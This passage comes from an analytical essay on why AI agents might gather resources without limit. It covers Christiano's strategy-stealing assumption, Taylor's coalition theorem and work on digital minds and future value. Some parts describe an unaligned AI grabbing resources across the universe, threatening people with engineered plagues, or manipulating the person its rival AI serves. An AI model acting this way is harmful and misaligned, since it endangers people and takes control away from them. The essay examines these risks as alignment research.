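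Few things need this kind of protection. Nebel notes that people have no reason to preserve sandcastles or chalk drawings for as long as possible, or to prolong a pleasant sensation when a better one is available. An agent can use resources to replace these things, just as it can replace paperclips.

### What nobody can recover

Nebel's example of a lost object is the second book of Aristotle's *Poetics*. He argues that people would have a reason to recover it if they could, although that reason can't come from Cohen's principle, which covers only things that exist. The book is a text, so any copy with the right words would do, and recovering it means finding out what those words were. A burnt painting, however, is gone even if an agent later learns where every brushstroke was.

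Suppose someone burns the only copy of a letter. As far as physicists know, the basic laws governing the fire are reversible, so the exact state of the ash, smoke, air and light afterwards still determines what the letter said. But an agent might need nearly all of that information to recover the text. A sheet of paper gives off something like 10²³ photons as it burns. Some may escape into space, and no spacecraft can catch up with them.

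When part of a record is lost, the rest may not contain the answer. Suppose the only record of a yes or no is whether two coins show the same side, and each coin is equally likely to show heads or tails. If someone throws one coin into the sea, the other still has an even chance of showing heads whether the answer was yes or no, so an agent can't learn the answer from it, no matter how long it studies the coin.

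More computation doesn't help either. Suppose the missing text is one sentence of ten words, each of which could have been any of a thousand. At Lloyd's rate for ordinary matter, a one-kilogram computer could run through all 10³⁰ possible sentences in well under a second. The right sentence would be among them, but the agent would have nothing to test them against. An agent trying encryption keys, by contrast, can recognize the correct key because it turns the message into readable text. Knowledge of the writer's style would make some sentences more likely than others, and the agent would have to settle for those probabilities.

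People sometimes give up a text as lost when it is only hard to read. The eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 turned a library of scrolls at Herculaneum into lumps of charcoal. In 2023, entrants in a public competition used X-ray scans and machine learning to read passages from a scroll that nobody could unroll. Money, computers and skilled people helped because the ink had survived.

An agent whose treasure is missing usually can't be sure that every trace of it is gone, and this could make the agent seek more resources than one guarding a planet. The guard stops expanding when the danger to the planet outweighs the gain in safety, but the searching agent has no treasure to endanger. If it wants nothing else and sees even a tiny chance of finding another trace, it could keep acquiring resources for the search until there was nowhere left to look.

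### Being ahead of someone else

Some goals depend on what other agents have. The economist Fred Hirsch called goods positional if people value them for how they are distributed rather than how many exist. Suppose two agents each want to own the taller tower. If one has 100 tonnes of steel and the other has 90, doubling both amounts still leaves the first agent ahead. When agents care only about their rank and there are no ties, more steel can move one agent up only by moving another down.

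Steel is therefore useful to each agent but not to the group as a whole. Destroying resources can also serve a positional goal. The agent with 90 tonnes could take the lead by adding 11 tonnes to its own tower or by wrecking 11 tonnes of its rival's.

The agents have an unusually strong reason to keep accumulating because they are rivals. Each cares only about rank, so it has no other use for its steel, and its lead is safe only until the other builds higher. Bostrom treats competition mainly as a reason why expansion may not be worthwhile, but for these two agents it is the only reason to expand, since either one alone in the universe would have the tallest tower with a single brick.

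Some kinds of rank can't be gained with more resources. In 1953, Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay became the first climbers known to have reached the top of Everest and returned, and no amount of oxygen and rope would let anyone now do it before them.

### One hundred years and fifty light years

The speed of light limits an agent with a deadline much sooner than one that plans to use a supercluster. Suppose the agent wants the largest possible monument on Earth in exactly 100 years. A spacecraft has to travel to a star and the matter has to travel back, so matter from more than 50 light years away can't arrive in time. More than a thousand stars are within that distance, but the Milky Way has at least a hundred billion.

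The agent can use energy to save time on the journey. If it spends no time on acceleration, braking or mining, it can reach the following distances:

| Speed in both directions | Energy to bring one kilogram to that speed | Farthest source of matter |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the speed of light | 4.5 × 10¹⁴ J | 5 light years |
| 50% | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ J | 25 light years |
| 90% | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ J | 45 light years |
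| 99% | 5.5 × 10¹⁷ J | 49.5 light years |

Going from 10% to 50% of the speed of light takes about 31 times as much energy per kilogram and increases the volume of space that can be reached in a given time by a factor of 125. Going from 90% to 99% takes nearly five times as much energy but increases the distance covered in that time by only a tenth. Extra energy therefore saves much less travel time close to the speed of light than it does at low speeds.

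A later deadline helps much more. Extending it from 100 years to 200 doubles the limit to 100 light years, so the agent can draw on eight times the volume. Letting the agent build monuments wherever it found matter would help as much, because the spacecraft wouldn't have to return.

Some goals take a certain amount of time by definition. An agent can't grow a 300-year-old oak in a century. With mature technology it might assemble a tree with 300 rings, but the tree would be new, like the copied painting.

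Once the deadline passes, further resources are worthless to the agent. Bostrom notes that information has no value if it will never affect a decision. The agent with 32 paperclips has a reason to keep testing them because it could still replace a bad one. If its goal were to have 32 paperclips at noon on a certain day, it couldn't correct a mistake it found the next morning, so it would have no reason to test them then unless it doubted that the deadline had passed.

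A goal with a short deadline may still endanger people near the agent. The deadline puts most of the universe out of reach, but it also gives the agent a reason to use the closest matter first. An agent with a thousand years could send for material from other stars, while one with a week would have to use what was already on Earth.

### Which readings survive

The four readings give different results for these goals, even for an agent with mature technology:

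| Goal | Useful | Exchangeable | Sufficient | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting one region, or making 32 paperclips | Yes | Largely | Nearly, if no rival interferes | Only if the dangers of expanding shrink as fast as the gains |
| Keeping an original | Yes, for protection and records | Not for the object itself | Only while the object exists and the agent can identify it | On the same condition as for a region |
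| Recovering a lost text | Yes, if traces remain | Not for missing traces | No | Possibly, while the agent still hopes to find a trace |
| Outranking a rival | Yes, for each agent but not for the group | Yes, if the contest is over resources | Only for the agent that can get more | Yes, while the rival can respond |
| Finishing by a date | Yes, if they can arrive in time | Energy can replace time only up to the speed of light | No | No, because their value ends at the deadline |

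## Resources held for people to spend later

The agents discussed so far knew what they wanted before they started gathering resources. An aligned AI, meaning one that tries to do what the people it works for want, may have to start without knowing, because people disagree about the long run and few have considered what they would do with a galaxy. A rival that wants only paperclips could start converting matter at once. But if free energy and matter can serve almost any goal, the aligned AI needn't fall behind, because it can gather the same resources and let people choose a use later. The claim that these resources suit almost any goal is therefore a reason for hope about aligned AI as well as for alarm about resource-gathering machines.

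In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) turns this hope into an explicit premise. If people control 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls 1%, he hopes that, on average, at least 99% of the universe's resources will go to things people like. This requires that for any strategy the AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has an analogous strategy that gains them a similar amount of "flexible" influence, meaning influence they can decide how to use later. "Stealing" is a game theory term for using a strategy that another player could have used, and doesn't involve taking anything.

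### Ninety-nine copies of one strategy

The figure of 99% comes from an argument by Jessica Taylor, in *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. Each of n players picks an action, and player i then receives a share

fᵢ(x, a₁, …, aₙ)

where x is some fact about the world that the players may not know. No share is negative, and the shares add up to 1. The game is symmetric, so if two players swap actions, they swap shares.

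Suppose a coalition contains at least (k − 1)/k of the players, for some whole number k, and knows the rule by which the others choose. Taylor proves that it can secure an expected share of at least (k − 1)/k, whatever x is. For example, suppose there are a hundred players, and one of them is the AI, which mines asteroids with probability 0.7 and builds solar panels with probability 0.3. The other 99 each choose independently with the same odds. All hundred players behave alike, and the game treats them alike, so each expects a hundredth of the total. The 99 don't need to share a secret plan, which is useful because a large group is easier to spy on than a small one.

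A minority has no such guarantee. In one of Taylor's games, only the players who choose the most popular action get anything. If 51 players secretly agree on one of a million actions, the other 49 will almost certainly get nothing. People would therefore need to start with most of the resources to have that guarantee.

The symmetry is also hard to find outside a game. If the AI digs up the iron under its own factory, the other 99 can't dig up the same iron. Taylor suggests treating an action as a way of turning one's own circumstances into resources, but she admits that it isn't obvious how to interpret in this way what a rival does so that others can copy it.

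### The step that needs a currency

In the theorem, every player receives shares, but what they are shares of is left unspecified. For Christiano's purpose, these must be shares of something that the rival can turn into paperclips and people can turn into whatever they eventually choose. Money works in the simplest case. He writes that an aligned AI can copy a money-making strategy exactly and put the proceeds into a different bank account.

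A rival might not stockpile resources at all, but land a factory at each star and turn the matter there directly into paperclips. Copying this plan exactly would leave people with paperclips, so their AI has to copy the voyage and the landing but stop before the last step and keep the hydrogen. When Wei Dai questioned him at length in the comments, Christiano described the assumption as the claim that good plans for affecting the long run can be translated into plans for acquiring flexible influence.

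This translation is easy for hydrogen, which an agent with fusion can turn into many other materials, but it may fail for intelligence. The most important failure Christiano lists is that people might learn to build smart AIs without learning to build aligned ones. For example, if every smart AI inevitably wanted paperclips, building one would be a good plan only for someone who wanted paperclips.

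Wei Dai asked what happens if people don't realize that something is valuable, such as a strategic location, a reputation or a technology that takes a long time to develop. Christiano answered that if people expect their rivals' resources to prove more useful than their own, their AI can infer that it should collect what the rivals collect. He added that even an AI that understood nothing about its users should do no worse than one looking for a strategy that helps with many long-term goals. Dai replied that in chess, he might know that a superhuman opponent was gaining better positions and still have no idea how to respond, short of letting his own program play to win.

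The reply works well for hydrogen, which can be weighed, but less well for a chess position, which has no value outside the game and is hard to judge even within it. Knowing that resources are flexible helps less the more a contest depends on things like positions and reputations.

### Two groups with the same energy

Flexible resources can also be worth very different amounts once their owners decide how to use them. Suppose two groups each hold 240 million tonnes of hydrogen and can fuse it into iron. Each store can supply about six terawatts for a million years.

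One group values living people. A human body gives off about 100 watts of heat, all of which comes from food. If the group grows its food under lamps and the crops turn 2% of the light into food energy, each person needs 5,000 watts of light. If air, water, warmth and everything else take another 1,000 watts per person, the group can keep a billion people alive at a time with 6 trillion watts.

The other group values minds that run on efficient computers at 50 watts each, and it can run 120 billion of them. These figures are assumptions, but their ratio matches an illustration in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020), in which the energy that sustains one person for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year.

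The first group has less than 1% of the lives but half of the hydrogen. If both groups send out probes and collect ten times as much hydrogen, each will still have half, but the difference in the number of lives will grow from 119 billion to 1.19 trillion. The strategy-stealing assumption concerns only the hydrogen, so it holds perfectly in this example.

This holds partly because each group lives off its own stored resources. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if people keep producing digital minds until wages fall to the cost of running one more, those wages may be too low for a human to live on. People with only their labour to sell would then lose out to cheaper digital minds, and the human share of resources could shrink.

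Shulman and Bostrom also expect that digital minds could think thousands of times faster than people. They cite Robin Hanson's estimate that doubling a mind's speed would at first take about twice the hardware. If power use also doubles, the faster mind would use up its hydrogen in half the time and get about as many years of experience from it. Speed would help most if the group had a deadline.

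### What a share measures

A group's share of resources measures how well it can compete with others, whether by bidding, defending itself or gathering more. It is a poor measure of how well the group's members live. *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* describes a compromise in which digital minds receive the vast majority of resources and humans keep some. The reasoning is that a world full of digital minds would produce far more than a world without them. Suppose this arrangement multiplied the two groups' combined hydrogen by a hundred, and the group that values living people received 1% of the new total. Its share would fall from 50% to 1%, but it could support two billion people instead of one billion. The group would also depend on the other side keeping the bargain, since a group with 1% has no guaranteed strategy in Taylor's game.

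Some values can be satisfied without any share of the resources. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a digital mind that prefers that at least fourteen stars exist, a preference the universe already satisfies. Philosophers dispute whether satisfying such a preference adds to anyone's well-being, since some count only preferences that are reasonable or that the mind itself endorses.

There is also no agreed unit for comparing what the two groups achieve. Doubling every number in an agent's utility function changes none of its choices, so the numbers alone are not evidence that one agent cares more than another. Energy can be measured in joules regardless of who holds it, so a share of resources is much easier to define than a share of value.

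One way round this is to compare each outcome with the best that someone with a particular moral view could hope for. In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in the Better Futures series from the research organization Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) give extinction a value of 0 and a future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go a value of 1. They call a moral view easygoing if a wide range of futures would score highly on it, and fussy if only a narrow range would.

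On a linear view, value grows in proportion to resources, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the value possible. On a bounded view, value has a ceiling, and a civilization could come close to it with a single galaxy if the ceiling is low enough.

The table shows what 99% or 1% of the resources would be worth on three views, if people used their share as well as possible by their own standards. In the last column, the rival fills its 1% with suffering.

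| How people value the future | People hold 99%, the rest becomes paperclips | People hold 1%, the rest becomes paperclips | People hold 99%, the rest becomes suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good minus bad, with no ceiling | 99% | 1% | 98% |
| Good minus bad, with a low ceiling on the result | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Good and bad scored separately, each with the same low limit | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | about 0 |

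On the third view, the suffering in the rival's 1% of the universe cancels everything people do with their 99%. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that even one star system's worth of bad outcomes, among all the stars within reach, could be enough to remove half of the possible value. People with such values should worry more about what happens in the rest of the universe than about enlarging their own share. Christiano notes that a large majority can do more than copy a minority's strategy, because it can stop the minority from doing something bad.

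The second view is the only easygoing one in the table, and Moorhouse and MacAskill find it implausible. On this view, if a million galaxies of good exactly balanced a million galaxies of bad, adding one star system of happy lives could raise the value of the whole from zero to nearly the maximum.

They also argue that the best uses of matter may produce far more value per kilogram than almost any other use. If the best use were a thousand times better than the one people chose, people with a linear view and 99% of the universe would achieve only about 0.1% of what was possible. The evidence for such large differences is thin. Incomes and city sizes vary this much, and in one survey more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But these findings are weak evidence about what a mature civilization could build.

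A future could also score low without being bleak. A contributor to the *Better Futures* discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse says that a future with a hundred-thousandth of the best possible value needn't be barren. Even our own world without its harm and pain might score that low. A narrow target can also be a likely one if people aim for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* draws a comparison with aeroplanes, which are common because engineers set out to build them, even though very few ways of shaping metal produce one.

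### People as the record of what people want

Christiano lists eleven ways in which the strategy-stealing assumption could fail. In a comment on the post, Lukas Finnveden sorts most of them into three groups: some goals make it easier to gather flexible influence, real contests don't always have a fixed prize, and people want things other than influence. The need to keep people alive falls in the last group because people want to live, and in the first because an AI that intends to do what they want may need them alive to find out what that is.

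Keeping people alive takes very little energy. At 6,000 watts each, eight billion people would use about a ten-trillionth of the Sun's output. The greater problem is that people give their AI a weakness. A paperclip maximizer could threaten to release an engineered plague or destroy the ecosystems that people depend on, and the people's AI might have no equivalent threat. Christiano adds that the weakness may be on the other side, because machines also rely on complicated infrastructure.

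Christiano considers putting some people into cold storage until the danger has passed. He thinks this would work, although most people would hate it, and that it almost certainly won't be necessary. But cold storage would mainly protect the record of what people want. Those who care about the lives they are living now would lose years that no amount of hydrogen could replace. Christiano describes this as the difficulty of separating humans as a "repository of values" from humans as something people care about.

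A rival could also change what people want without harming them. If an AI's goal is to do whatever Paul wants, then someone who can manipulate Paul can redirect everything the AI has gathered. The hydrogen would be just as flexible as before, but the AI would turn it into the wrong thing. Paul could protect himself by speaking to almost nobody, but Christiano thinks people would find this much harder to accept than physical isolation. It would also make it harder for them to work out what they want, which was the reason for keeping their resources flexible. Freezing people would protect them from persuasion, but they couldn't think while frozen.

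### Spending along the way

People spend resources on their present lives, and they can't use what they spend to gain more. Christiano supposes that the unaligned AI invests all of its 1% in the future while people invest only a tenth of their 99%. The AI then invests 1% to their 9.9%, so it will end up with about 9% of the influence, which he rounds to 10%.

He regards this as a one-time advantage, because the resources people set aside for the long run can keep pace from then on. A majority might recover the loss by taxing savers. But this assumes that people leave their reserve alone. If they spent nine tenths of it again, the AI would have slightly more than they did. Repeatedly spending a fixed fraction threatens the reserve more than basic upkeep does, because the resources needed to support eight billion people stay the same however much their AI collects.

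Some people would also refuse to acquire resources in certain ways. Wei Dai suggests that the fastest strategy might involve running programs that suffer. Anyone who objected would have to use a slower method and get less for the same effort. So the conversion rate depends on people's values both when they acquire resources and when they spend them. Christiano thinks an agent without scruples could pull ahead unless the majority agreed to stop it. He expects people's short-term wishes to be mostly compatible with defence and gathering resources, though he says he isn't confident.

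### The cost of deciding late

Christiano argues that a delay of a few decades hardly affects how much of the universe people can use, because astronomical events take so long. Ord's figures support this, since people who spent a thousand years thinking would lose access to only about 3,000 of the 20 billion galaxies within reach. If value is proportional to the number of galaxies people can reach, that wait is worthwhile as long as it improves their decision by more than one part in seven million.

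Sending the probes first wouldn't avoid this loss. They could reach the departing galaxies, but a message sent a thousand years later could not, so the probes would have to act on their original instructions or wait forever.

People may need to decide sooner who owns these resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the first periods of settlement to capture essentially all the resources that will ever be available, and they think settlement could begin within years or decades if AI makes industry grow explosively. If whoever arrives first becomes the owner, a few people could control almost everything. Dividing the resources equally among everyone alive at the time might give many of them to people who waste them. The first generation able to fix its values permanently might also do so before it had thought much about them. *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* reports that MacAskill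 would rather aim for viatopia, a temporary state from which society can steer itself towards a near-best future. That would require people to keep both their resources and their freedom to change course.

Gathering matter early is also different from building with it early, and some uses are much easier to undo than others:

- Turning a steel city back into raw material is cheap for an agent with fusion. A single gram of hydrogen releases enough energy to smelt about a hundred tonnes of iron from ore, at the theoretical minimum.
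- Fusing hydrogen into iron is harder to reverse. If people later want carbon for living things, making each kilogram from iron takes as much energy as fusing an eighth of a kilogram of hydrogen. Once an AI has fused all its hydrogen and spent the energy, fusion can't supply any more.
- Turning matter entirely into radiation loses at least half of it for good, because matter made from energy comes with an equal mass of antimatter.

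The group that values digital minds would want the extra energy from the last of these conversions, while the group that values living people would want to keep the matter. An AI that doesn't yet know which group it is working for should therefore keep its hydrogen and convert only what it needs.

A competitor may make it difficult to hold resources for people to spend later. Wei Dai describes an unaligned AI that uses up resources important for human goals in order to get resources important for its own. If the aligned AI does the same, people may learn which resources they wanted only after those resources are gone. Dai thought this objection didn't apply, because Christiano had described the approach as an interim one. People would move on to something better, perhaps within a thousand years, before using most of the universe's resources.

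This protects distant galaxies better than it protects the Earth. Suppose both AIs take the Earth apart to launch their first probes sooner. People would keep their full share of the stars. But if someone concluded a century later that the Earth's forests, or the places where their family had lived, mattered most, they could not buy them back.

Wei Dai raises another drawback of delay, which depends on how much an AI has computed rather than how many years have passed. Some philosophers think that agents who can never communicate might still strike bargains by reasoning about each other, and an agent might get better terms by committing itself before learning too much. Thinking for a long time could then be a disadvantage. Finnveden replies that only knowledge relevant to the bargain would matter, so an AI could safely spend years designing better cooling systems. He suggests that people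 could also have the AI refuse to bargain with other worlds during the competition, and later replace it with one that had learned nothing from that period.
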